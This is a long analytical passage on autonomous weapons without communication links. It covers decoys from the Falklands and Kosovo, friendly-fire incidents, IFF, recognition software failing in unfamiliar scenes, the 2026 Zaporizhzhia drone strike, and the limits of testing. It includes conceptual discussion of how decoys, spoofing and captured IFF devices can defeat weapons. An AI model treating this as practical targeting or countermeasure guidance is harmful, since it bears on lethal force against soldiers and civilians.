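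Gordon Brooks, who served as an officer on the ship, reconstructed the attack from logs, official reports and interviews in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?* (2022). In his account, the pilots climbed briefly to use their radar, chose the largest of three ships, fired and turned for home. The frigate HMS *Ambuscade* detected the missiles 22 miles away. At about ten miles a minute, they would reach the frigate in a little over two minutes.

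*Ambuscade* fired chaff, and the missiles probably locked onto it for a moment before flying through it. When they lost that lock, they searched again. The carrier HMS *Hermes* and the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor* were ahead. *Hermes* was bow-on and trailing its own chaff, while *Atlantic Conveyor* was side-on and had none. The missiles turned towards *Atlantic Conveyor* and hit it near the stern. Fire spread through the cargo, which included fuel and cluster bombs. Twelve of the 149 people aboard died, according to Think Defence, and the ship later sank. The commander of the British land forces called it the "most serious loss of the war".

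Accounts of the attack agree more on the chaff's effect than on the pilots' target. According to Royal Museums Greenwich, a sailor from *Ambuscade* wrote to his parents two days later that his ship's decoy rockets had diverted the missile, which then hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*. Hansard records that a defence minister told Parliament in 1983 that the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" and locked onto the container ship at the edge of their search area. Admiral Sandy Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, thought the pilots had probably fired at *Ambuscade*. Brooks concludes that their target was *Hermes*.

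Brooks also found that the container ship had been turned the wrong way. It was supposed to point its stern at any missile so that it reflected less radar, but an order from *Hermes* put it on a course that exposed its side. Brooks suspects that someone garbled the order in the rush. Woodward wrote in his diary that using merchant ships as "spare targets" was probably not a good idea unless they also had chaff, but he told Brooks he would not have authorised turning the ship into danger.

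The *Atlantic Conveyor* was carrying military supplies, so Argentina had not hit an uninvolved ship. But the missiles could not detect the cargo, and a neutral container ship in the same position would have produced much the same radar echo.

A communication link might not have changed the result. The missiles' radar switched on about five miles from the expected position of *Hermes*, and everything that followed took roughly 30 seconds. An Argentine operator watching a radar picture would have seen a large echo and probably let the attack continue. To stop it, the operator would have needed a picture clear enough to identify the ship and a reason to spare it.

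Five days later another Exocet met chaff from the frigate HMS *Avenger* and fell harmlessly into the sea, according to the Royal Naval Association's *30 May*. What a deceived weapon hits depends partly on what else is in front of it and on whether its designer lets it search again. A second search helps the weapon defeat decoys, but it also puts everyone nearby at risk of being hit. The Hague rule requires a torpedo to become harmless after missing, which is the safer option.

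### Pilots and decoys over Kosovo

People fall for decoys too. When NATO bombed Serbian forces in 1999 to drive them out of Kosovo, the Serbs protected one bridge by building a fake one out of plastic sheeting 300 metres away. The Independent says that NATO aircraft destroyed the fake many times, and that dummy tanks made of logs and old lorry wheels took many more hits than real ones.

How often NATO pilots hit decoys in Kosovo is disputed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nine Myths About Kosovo* calls the claim that they mostly hit decoys a myth. The tank figures do not settle the question, because NATO's final count was 93 tanks hit, 26 of them beyond repair, while the Serbian commander admitted losing 13.

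Such numbers should be treated with caution, because pilots did not always believe that the decoys they bombed were real. Phil Haun, an American pilot who carried out 73 strikes in the campaign, explains in *Attacking Fielded Forces* (2019) that pilots flying above 10,000 feet could hardly tell a decoy from a tank, and often did not try. They bombed whatever they found, and if it vanished, it had probably been a decoy. Bombs were plentiful and targets were rare, so wasting some bombs was better than letting a real tank escape.

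Two of Haun's missions show when a person in contact with others does better. In April a radar aircraft reported a convoy of 50 vehicles, but its radar could not show who was in them. Haun flew over and saw that the convoy was a column of refugees. He then learned that a Predator drone's camera had spotted armoured vehicles nearby, found them and destroyed a self-propelled gun.

In May, Haun attacked a barn. The village was known to hold Serbian tanks, and muddy tracks led from military earthworks to the building. These clues were genuine, but the tanks had left the day before. The farmer and his wife had since moved their sheep inside, and they were in the adjoining house when the first bomb fell, but they escaped. Haun believed the attack had succeeded until he visited the farm more than ten years later. During the attack he had permission from headquarters and a working radio, but nobody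 he could reach had looked inside the barn that day.

The pilots' approach to decoys may appeal to armies with cheap drones. On the earlier estimates, a drone with terminal guidance costs about $750 to $860 per hit. If half the objects it hits are decoys, each real target costs about $1,500 to $1,700, still well below the $2,900 estimate for a fibre-optic drone at ten kilometres. An army that considered only money could therefore accept hitting decoys half the time, but that reasoning fails where tractors and buses also look like targets.

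### Testing operators against software

No published study appears to have compared operators with autonomous weapons against the same decoys. A useful trial would scatter real military vehicles, disguised ones, decoys and civilian vehicles over a test range, then have three groups choose what to attack:

- software working alone from the drone's camera
- operators who see only the same video
- operators who see the video and can also consult a second drone, a map and recent intelligence

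Comparing the software with operators who have only the video would show whether people recognize deception better than software does. Comparing those operators with the ones who also have outside information would show how much that information helps. If operators with only the video did no better than the software, an army would have little reason to protect a video link merely so that someone could watch.

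The trial should record what a weapon attacks after a decoy or disguise has misled it, because a count of recognition failures alone would not distinguish a harmless miss from a hit on a bus. It should also include jammed and blurred video, and give operators no more time than they would have in combat. The organisers would need about 300 attacks by each group to distinguish reliably between one that is deceived by 20% of decoys and one that is deceived by 30%.

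Trials comparing the software with human operators would also have to let the decoy makers learn from each round. Haun found that the same tactics rarely worked in Kosovo for more than a few days. Either the software or the operators might win the first round and lose the third, and the trials would show which recovers faster.

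## Hitting one's own side

Software that correctly recognises a tank can still attack one from its own side. Russia and Ukraine both went to war in 2022 with Soviet-designed tanks, and each has since captured some of the other's, so software may identify a T-72 in a drone's camera image without determining which army is using it.

Combat identification means telling friend, enemy and neutral apart before firing. Armed forces do it with coded radio replies, shared maps of their own positions, recognition by appearance, and rules on who may be where. A weapon without a communication link gets no updates to the map or the rules, and no one can check the identifications it makes from radio replies or appearance.

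### Telling friend from enemy

In Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a ground station or aircraft sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft automatically sends back a coded reply. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of an official inquiry, lists five IFF modes, including the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. The exchange runs directly between the two parties, so it can work when a weapon has no link to its operators, but both sides need the right codes. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is poor evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken.

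Blue-force tracking is a network that reports the current positions of one's own forces. A weapon can carry a record of those positions at launch, but without a link it gets no updates.

Recognizing a target by its shape, heat or radio emissions needs no communication link. It fails when two things look alike, a mistake both people and software make. In 1994, according to GAO, the pilots of two American F-15s over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. An American radar plane responsible for controlling the helicopters was in the air at the time.

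Rules on who may be where also work without a link, as long as nobody changes them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, more than 1,000 aircraft flew over the country each day along what UPI (2003) calls "airborne highways". On the ground, commanders can draw a line that friendly troops will not cross before a set hour. If the troops advance faster than planned, commanders cannot update a drone already in flight.

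Pilots can also hit their own side. On 23 March 2003 an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a company of US Marines at Nasiriyah. Investigators blamed several factors, including poor communications links and a battle plan that had changed during the fighting, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004). They found that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had.

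### How quickly stored positions go out of date

Suppose a drone is searching a square two kilometres on each side, and its stored map shows a friendly patrol in the middle. Soldiers walking at 1.5 metres per second could be 900 metres away after ten minutes. To be sure of not hitting them, the drone would have to avoid a circle covering more than 60% of the square. After 16 minutes the patrol could be anywhere in the square. A vehicle starting from the same point at ten metres per second could reach any corner in under two and a half minutes.

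A smaller margin leaves the drone more ground to search but protects the patrol less. The map also omits any unit that arrives after launch. The map may already be wrong at launch, because a unit whose satellite navigation is jammed can report a false position.

A network can also supply old data. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet over the Red Sea after its sailors mistook the jet for a Houthi cruise missile. The ship had repeatedly lost Link 16, a network for sharing positions, in the hours and days before it fired. According to The War Zone, the ship's IFF system sometimes displayed stale data, and the sailors on watch did not know the system was not working.

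Old position data are most dangerous when they have no timestamp. A drone could store the time of each friendly position, widen the safety margin around it as the data age, and end the search once the margins cover the search area. This would protect the patrol but, based on the figures above, would end many searches within 15 minutes.

The Gettysburg case also shows that friendly forces under fire can ask the shooters to stop if they have a link to them. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The crew ignored or did not hear some calls to cease fire, so a working radio was not enough. But if a drone without a link attacked friendly troops, they could reach its operators at once and the operators would still be unable to call it off.

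### The mix of friendly and enemy vehicles

Suppose a drone's software attacks 95% of the enemy vehicles it sees and 5% of the friendly ones. The share of its attacks that hit friends depends heavily on which vehicles are present. For 100 vehicles, the average results are:

| Friendly vehicles present | Enemy vehicles attacked | Friendly vehicles attacked | Share of attacks that hit friends |
|---|---|---|---|
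| 10 | 85.5 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 90 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 32% |
| 99 | 0.95 | 4.95 | 84% |

The software is equally accurate in every row. If commanders reduce the friendly share of vehicles from half to a tenth, the share of attacks that hit friends falls from 5% to 0.6%. If half the vehicles were still friendly, developers would have to cut the error rate on friendly vehicles from 5% to just under 0.6% to get the same improvement. Keeping friendly vehicles out of the search area therefore matters as much as improving the software.

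Crews launch drones from behind their own lines, so nearly all the vehicles a drone first flies over are friendly. Its software should not start searching for targets until the drone has crossed the front. Spoofing can defeat that safeguard by making the drone start searching too early or by turning it back over its own side.

The error rate applies each time a drone inspects a vehicle. If each drone has a 5% chance of wrongly attacking a friendly truck and ten drones pass it, the chance that at least one attacks is about 40%, assuming their errors are independent. Even software with a low error rate can therefore endanger an army's own side when it uses many drones.

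### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. It still did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, succeeding against eight and probably the ninth.

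The first was a British Tornado, one of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. Their missile killed both airmen instantly.

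The Ministry of Defence's summary sets out how several faults combined:

- The Patriot's computer used criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. A Tornado descending to land fitted them.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay with another battery, so they lacked a full picture of the airspace.
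- The battery had no Mode 1 codes, possibly because it lacked voice and data connections to headquarters.
- The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. There is no firm evidence that it answered a single query during the mission.
- The procedures for returning aircraft did not take account of where the Patriots were.

The inquiry also criticised the rules for firing at anti-radiation missiles and the instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. The Tornado's crew had followed the published speeds and heights. Crews could use the procedure for a failed IFF only if they knew about the failure.

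Of the two cases, this one is closer to a weapon without a link because the battery was isolated. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even with its IFF silent, if they had had a wider picture of the airspace.

The second aircraft was shot down despite better communication links. On 2 April a US Navy F/A-18 was flying back to its carrier from near Karbala when a Patriot battery mistook it for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then detected the jet and also took it for a missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official finding that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre ordered two missiles fired, and they killed the pilot, Lieutenant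 Nathan White, who UPI reports had named American Patriots as one of his main worries in his last email home.

A link helps with identification only if it brings in independent information. The second battery's report seemed to confirm the first, but both crews had made the same error. Drones running the same software could fail in the same way if each treated another's mistaken match as independent confirmation.

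In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its crew believed was an enemy one.

The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that American air-defence systems shared much less information than people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". It criticised how crews used the Patriot. The system was largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack, but in the war there were only nine missile engagements and 41,000 friendly flights.

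Those numbers are a real example of the effect in the table. Patriots shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights, yet friendly aircraft were two of the 11 targets in the board's count. The panel reckoned that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure was likely to occur.

In May 2004 the British government said it was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations, including checking every aircraft's IFF by challenge and reply after take-off and changing the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every kind of IFF failure. The American panel called for repairs to Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training. American forces have since replaced Mode 4 with Mode 5, but the Gettysburg's system sometimes failed to display Mode 5 replies.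 The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in its ships' combat systems since the Gettysburg incident.

### Friendly fire in the Iran war

On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM, the US headquarters for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones.

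A Kuwaiti fighter probably shot down the three US F-15s, although the term "air defences" suggests a missile battery on the ground. Rogoway (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down...*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that one F/A-18 fired three missiles and hit all three jets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also cites people familiar with the episode who pointed to Kuwaiti aircraft.

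A former American fighter pilot told the magazine that pilots should query an unknown aircraft's IFF and, if they get no friendly reply, identify it by eye. It is not clear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on or whether the Kuwaiti pilot queried them. The Kuwaitis had reason to be nervous. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before, and that week a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian strike aircraft heading for an air base, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*.

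More than six months after friendly fire destroyed three US F-15Es, there was still no full public explanation, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists four F-15Es destroyed by early October, so friendly fire accounted for three of the losses and Iran for one.

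An F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, in the war's fourth apparent loss of an American fighter to friendly fire. The loss followed several Iranian drone and missile launches. CENTCOM preliminarily attributed it to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). A US official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The Pentagon has announced that it will replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting".

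Supporters of autonomous weapons can point out that people were in charge of the weapons in all these cases, from the Patriots to the F-16. Some of those people had working radios and still fired on friendly forces. Requiring a person to approve each attack does not prevent fratricide.

But the cases do not show that a weapon without a link would do better. Pilots and air-defence crews can usually query a transponder and call headquarters, and most friendly aircraft follow agreed routes. A drone searching for vehicles near a front line has few of these aids, and most trucks carry no transponder. The cases also do not provide an error rate for such a drone, because aircraft and trucks are very different targets.

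Past friendly-fire incidents are useful mainly as a guide to causes. Broken transponders, missing codes and stale displays can mislead a drone's software as easily as a crew, and without a communication link nobody can correct the mistake after launch.

### Friendly troops and drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, keeping drones away from friendly troops depends mostly on people. Operators consult the Mission Control application and watch the video before they strike. Soldiers on both sides have worn coloured tape, and Russian forces painted letters such as Z on their vehicles in 2022, which helped distinguish them from similar Ukrainian ones. These markings need no network and are visible on camera. But mud and snow can cover them, and the enemy can copy them.

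Coordination between units fills some gaps in identification. An operator who sees an unexpected squad in a trench can ask the neighbouring unit whether it sent one. A drone without a communication link can store that unit's plan before launch but can't check with the unit afterwards.

When drones search with little supervision, the distance between the two armies probably protects Ukrainian troops more than other safeguards do. The AI-guided drones that attack Russian supply convoys far behind the front meet almost no Ukrainian military vehicles there, so they have little need to tell the two armies apart. Distance was also Ukrainian soldiers' main protection in the reported test of ten drones near Bakhmut. This protection is least reliable in the contested strip between the armies, where small groups of soldiers from both sides may shelter in neighbouring buildings.

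Neither army publishes figures on how often its drones hit its own troops. Both have an interest in keeping such incidents quiet, and an explosion may leave little evidence of who launched the drone. The best-documented Ukrainian strike on a friendly country hit the Latvian fuel depot in May 2026, apparently because of disrupted navigation. Better recognition of Russian equipment would not have prevented it if the software could not determine which country the drone was over.

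### Identification without a network

A drone could carry a small identification friend or foe (IFF) device that sends a coded question to a vehicle before attacking it, and the drone would leave the vehicle alone if it received the right answer. This exchange requires no connection to headquarters, and it can work despite some jamming because the distance is short. If the drone is 200 metres from a friendly truck, and a jammer as powerful as the truck's transmitter is two kilometres away, the truck's reply reaches the drone a hundred times stronger than the jamming.

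Even an imperfect device would help. Suppose nine in ten friendly vehicles reply correctly, and failures to do so are unrelated to a vehicle's appearance. The drone in the earlier example would then attack 0.5% of friendly vehicles instead of 5%. If half the vehicles were friendly, about 0.5% of its attacks would hit friends, roughly the same share as with separation alone when a tenth were friendly.

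The drone should use the answer only as a reason to hold fire. Civilian vehicles, like enemy ones, would not answer, so software that treated silence as a sign of the enemy would make the drone more dangerous to bystanders.

The main drawback is that a vehicle can give away its position when it replies to a drone by radio. If 20 friendly drones an hour pass a hidden truck and each queries it ten times, the truck transmits 200 times an hour. Units such as Russia's Rubicon already search for drone operators' signals and could search for these replies as well. Weak, brief or directional replies would be harder to find, but they still have to be strong enough for the drone to receive.

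Passive markings avoid this problem because they do not transmit. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition forces painted an inverted V on their vehicles and fitted some with panels that showed up on thermal cameras. But anyone with a suitable camera can see such markings. Infrared beacons are easier to spot at night, both for a drone and for an enemy with night-vision equipment.

Encryption can stop a transponder from replying to enemy queries, but attack drones crash in enemy territory every day, and some fail to explode. An enemy who recovered a working device and its codes could send queries into a wood to find out whether friendly trucks were hidden there, or equip its own vehicles to send the correct replies so that drones would not attack them.

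Changing the codes every day would limit the damage from a captured device. But every truck would then need the new codes, including trucks in units cut off by jamming. A truck that missed the update would not answer, and the drone would have to rely on its camera.

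## Behaviour in conditions the weapon was not tested in

The friendly-fire calculations used a fixed error rate for the drone's software. In practice the rate depends on how closely the battlefield resembles the software's training images. Software that almost never mistook a tractor for a tank in a summer trial may do so often in snow. An operator watching the video might notice that the drone keeps marking the wrong things and stop using it. Without a link, the attacking side may learn of the errors only after a drone has hit a tractor, if it learns of them at all.

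### Why trained software fails without warning

Developers train recognition software on thousands of labelled pictures. After each batch, a program adjusts millions of numbers inside the software so that its answers match the labels more often. Nobody specifies which features the software should use. If most of the tanks in the pictures stand in mud and most of the cars on tarmac, the software can score well by recognising mud. Researchers call this a shortcut, and software that relies on it may mistake a car in a muddy field for a tank.

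The software's confidence may not fall when the camera is pointing at a type of object that was not in the training pictures. Many recognisers give every type on their list a score s, then convert the scores to percentages that add up to 100. The confidence in one type is e^s for that type divided by the sum of e^s for all the types. Suppose the list contains armoured vehicles, army trucks and cars, and the camera is pointing at a combine harvester, which was not in the training pictures. If the scores are 4, 1 and 0, the software reports an armoured vehicle with 94% confidence. The figure only compares the types on the list with one another, so it does not measure whether the object belongs on the list.

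A designer might allow attacks only above 90% confidence, but the harvester would exceed that threshold. Developers can check that the percentages are accurate, so that about nine in ten objects labelled with 90% confidence are labelled correctly. The result holds only for pictures like those used in the check. Other recognisers score each type of object separately and can report no match, which helps, but an unfamiliar object can still get a high score.

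The share of vehicles in military use can also change while the vehicles look the same. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* considers armoured vehicles and howitzers easy to recognise because they look unlike anything else a drone is likely to encounter. But both armies rely on civilian vehicles to reach the front, and a drone could hardly identify those as military without seeing uniformed soldiers climb in. Software that attacks every pickup would be wrong 10% of the time on a supply track where nine pickups in ten carry soldiers, and 90% of the time in a village where one in ten does, even if it recognised every pickup correctly.

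### Measured losses of accuracy

The clearest recent measurements come from radar. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested software that identifies vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images, which show the ground by day or night and through cloud. The images came from *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a public collection covering 40 civilian vehicle models. Shaya trained the software on images of vehicles on two simple kinds of ground, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on images from a factory, a city and woodland. Shaya repeated the experiment with the background blanked out, and again with the vehicle blanked out.

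| What the software could see | Accuracy on the training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

When a vehicle was removed from a picture taken on familiar ground, the software could still usually identify it, because it had learned which backgrounds went with which vehicles. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. On new ground, the background caused errors, so the software did better when the background was removed, though it was still wrong about 70% of the time.

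An ordinary test would not have revealed the shortcut. On MSTAR, an older set of radar pictures of ten military vehicles, the same kind of software scored 99.1%. It still scored 73.3% with the vehicle and most of its surroundings blanked out, leaving only a thin frame of ground.

The radar's downward viewing angle affected accuracy almost as much as the scenery did. Accuracy was 83 to 89% at the angle used in training. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Spreading the same total number of training pictures over more angles did not help.

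Shaya's last experiment used incomplete libraries of training pictures. When no vehicle type had pictures from near the test angle, accuracy was 22.4%. When most types had them, accuracy for the few without them fell to 9.0%, because the software misclassified most of their images as types that had them. An army that updated its software with new pictures of enemy vehicles, but not of local farm vehicles, might therefore make the software more likely to misidentify a farm vehicle as an enemy one.

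These figures are not error rates for a weapon, because telling 40 civilian models apart is much harder than telling a tank from a car, and the training used only two scenes. But other programs also show large drops. Official results on the same change of scene range from 12.9% to 33.6%, and *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, describes losses outside standard conditions as common. A larger model, which its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 16.8% in Shaya's test and relied on the background even more.

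General-purpose AI models trained on far more pictures may perform better in new scenery, but the largest models run in data centres, which a weapon without a link cannot connect to.

Ordinary cameras have similar trouble with camouflage. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), a study from the Dutch defence research institute TNO, Stein, Eker and colleagues trained software on 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It did substantially worse on vehicles under branches, nets or multi-spectral covers, which hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Most of the vehicles were still plainly visible, so the software had less trouble finding them than telling one type from another. Heat-sensing cameras work in the dark, but *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) notes that their pictures also vary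 greatly with weather, time of day and place.

Bad weather may be less dangerous to bystanders than unfamiliar scenery. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tests drone-detection software on the same computer-generated scenes in clear and bad weather. Every kind of bad weather reduced performance, mostly because the software missed drones rather than reporting drones that weren't there. A searching weapon that fails to detect its target in fog wastes a flight. It is uncertain whether this carries over to ground targets, because a village street contains more things that look like an army truck than the sky contains things that look like a drone.

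### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

The best-known killing of civilians by a drone of this kind was in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The Molniya, a drone built largely of plywood, normally needs a pilot to steer it by radio. *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said on 3 July that Russia had begun using an autonomous version there in large numbers.

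Three days later one of them exploded near a petrol station, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) quotes Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

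Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the investigation. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators told the newspaper that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. As the drone approached, its software was to choose the exact point to hit, most likely the propane tanks. Before it got that far, the drone failed to get round a building near the station, hit a wall and exploded.

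The drone had been flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Drones of this type that Ukraine recovered had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They contained Jetson Orin modules, small computers that the American chip maker Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. The memory was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts said it held pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code showing the kinds of target it had been trained to attack. dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* reports that these targets included propane tanks.

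Beskrestnov gave a similar description the day after the strike. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), he says the new Molniyas have no control channel or satellite navigation and usually run YOLOv5, a recognition program that anyone can download.

### What investigators showed and what they inferred

The evidence is strongest for the hardware. In July, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip the drones carried. New York Times reporters later photographed the modules inside two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were Jetson Orins.

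Neither of those was the drone that killed the three people. Investigators said they had examined its wreckage too, but Meduza notes that the article does not show it. The description of the memory comes from Ukrainian officials, who may well be right but are a party to the war. Outsiders would need a copy of the data to check. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

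The fatal drone was probably operating autonomously, judging by its onboard computer and target code. The lack of an antenna and of radio signals would also fit a drone flying to stored coordinates, or one that a pilot steered through a fibre-optic cable. Russia was testing a fibre-optic Molniya at about that time.

The parts found in one drone also don't reliably show what another of the same model contains. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that intercepted V2U drones, the Russian type that carried this equipment before the Molniya did, lacked the components an operator would need to control them. But Calibre Defence reports that Ukrainian intelligence has indicated that a pilot can fly the V2U. Russia may have built some V2Us with a communication link and some without.

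The claim about the propane tanks is a further inference. Target code shows which objects the software could recognise, but not which of them it recognised on 6 July. Investigators would need the last camera frames and the scores the software gave to the objects in them to establish that, and nobody has published either. The drone may have hit the wall before it selected a target.

### The target, the autonomy and the missing link

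Most of the danger came from the decision by someone on the Russian side to target a petrol station in a city. Any drone sent there would have endangered customers and passers-by, whether a person or software was steering it. This was probably not the only such attack. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that Russia had used AI-driven V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May.

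Autonomy may explain why the drone exploded where it did. A pilot with a clear picture might have steered around the building. The three victims might then have lived, or burning propane might have killed them and others. The known error was in flying, and no published evidence shows that the software misidentified anything, so the strike is weaker evidence of recognition failure than its reputation suggests.

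Without a communication link, nobody could turn the drone away when people were nearby. But operators who had sent it to a petrol station would probably not have done so even with a link. Evidence that they believed the station was closed or empty could change this assessment, because a camera and a working link might then have led them to turn it away.

A different use of the same technology would put more of the blame on the software. Beskrestnov says an operator can tell one of these drones, given information about what a warehouse looks like, to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse it detects. The building it attacks depends on its route and on what its software accepts as a match. The software might accept a school sports hall with a metal roof, even though the operator had not chosen the hall or anything near it.

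### What a test can show

Suppose a drone has the same chance p of a wrong strike on every flight. The chance of no wrong strikes in n independent flights is then (1 − p)^n. If testers see no wrong strikes, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made that result less than 5% likely. For 300 flights, this puts the upper limit on p at about 1%, since 0.99^300 is just under 0.05. In general, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of flights.

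| Trials without a wrong strike | Highest rate still plausible | Wrong strikes in 10,000 launches at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A single wrong strike in 300 trials raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate to about 1.6%. An army reassured by 300 faultless trials could still hit 100 wrong targets in a campaign, even if nothing had changed since the test.

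The conditions a weapon meets in use usually differ in some way from those it was tested in. Suppose a drone makes a wrong strike on one flight in 1,000 in summer and one in five in snow, but its developers tested it only in summer. If its next 10,000 flights include 9,000 in summer and 1,000 in snow, it will make about 9 wrong strikes in summer and 200 in snow. The developers could run more summer trials to estimate the summer rate more precisely, but they still wouldn't know the rate in snow.

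The trials must also differ from one another. Shaya notes that pictures of the same vehicle from neighbouring angles are almost duplicates. Similarly, flying over one parked truck 300 times is closer to repeating a single trial than to running 300 different ones, so using the formula would greatly overstate what the testers have learned.

Testing a weapon in every condition quickly becomes impractical. Four seasons, four kinds of weather, five kinds of terrain and three kinds of camouflage make 240 combinations, and 300 flights in each would take 72,000 flights. Developers can run most of the trials on a computer at little cost, but a simulation contains only the conditions that somebody thought to include. The realistic testing that the US directive requires has the same limit, even before accounting for an enemy's attempts to deceive the weapon.

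### Evidence lost after a strike

An army has to learn much of how a weapon behaves in unusual conditions from combat, but a weapon without a communication link cannot send back video of its mistakes or near misses.

The 2024 test near Bakhmut shows how little evidence of a weapon's behaviour may remain after an attack. According to Particle.news' *Ukrainian Maker Says Fully Autonomous Drones Killed Soldiers in 2024 Test*, the ten drones had no live video link, and the manufacturer relied on later reconnaissance, which found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers and a truck. The reconnaissance could not show what the other drones had attacked or missed, or why.

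Reconnaissance after the event also tends to understate the weapon's error rate. In an invented example, 1,000 searching drones hit 700 army vehicles and 50 civilian ones, and the rest hit nothing. Observers look mainly where they expect enemy troops, so they find 60% of the wrecked army vehicles but only 10% of the civilian ones. They therefore record 420 correct strikes and 5 wrong ones, an error rate of 1.2%, when the true rate is 6.7%. Any army that searches harder for its successes than for its mistakes will also underestimate the error rate.

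In Zaporizhzhia, the side under attack learned the most, because some of the drones failed to explode. Russia apparently foresaw this. Beskrestnov says in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) that the autonomous Molniya has a separate charge that destroys it if somebody opens the top cover. Such a charge keeps the software from the enemy, but it also destroys evidence that investigators of a civilian death would need. Russian developers may have learned only from the newspapers, if at all, that a building stopped one of their drones.

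An army could recover some of this evidence by sending a second drone to film a random sample of strikes. The sample would have to be random because if crews filmed only the attacks they expected to go well, the error rate would again look too low. The second drone would also need to transmit its footage over a link or return with it.

### Retraining and narrow use

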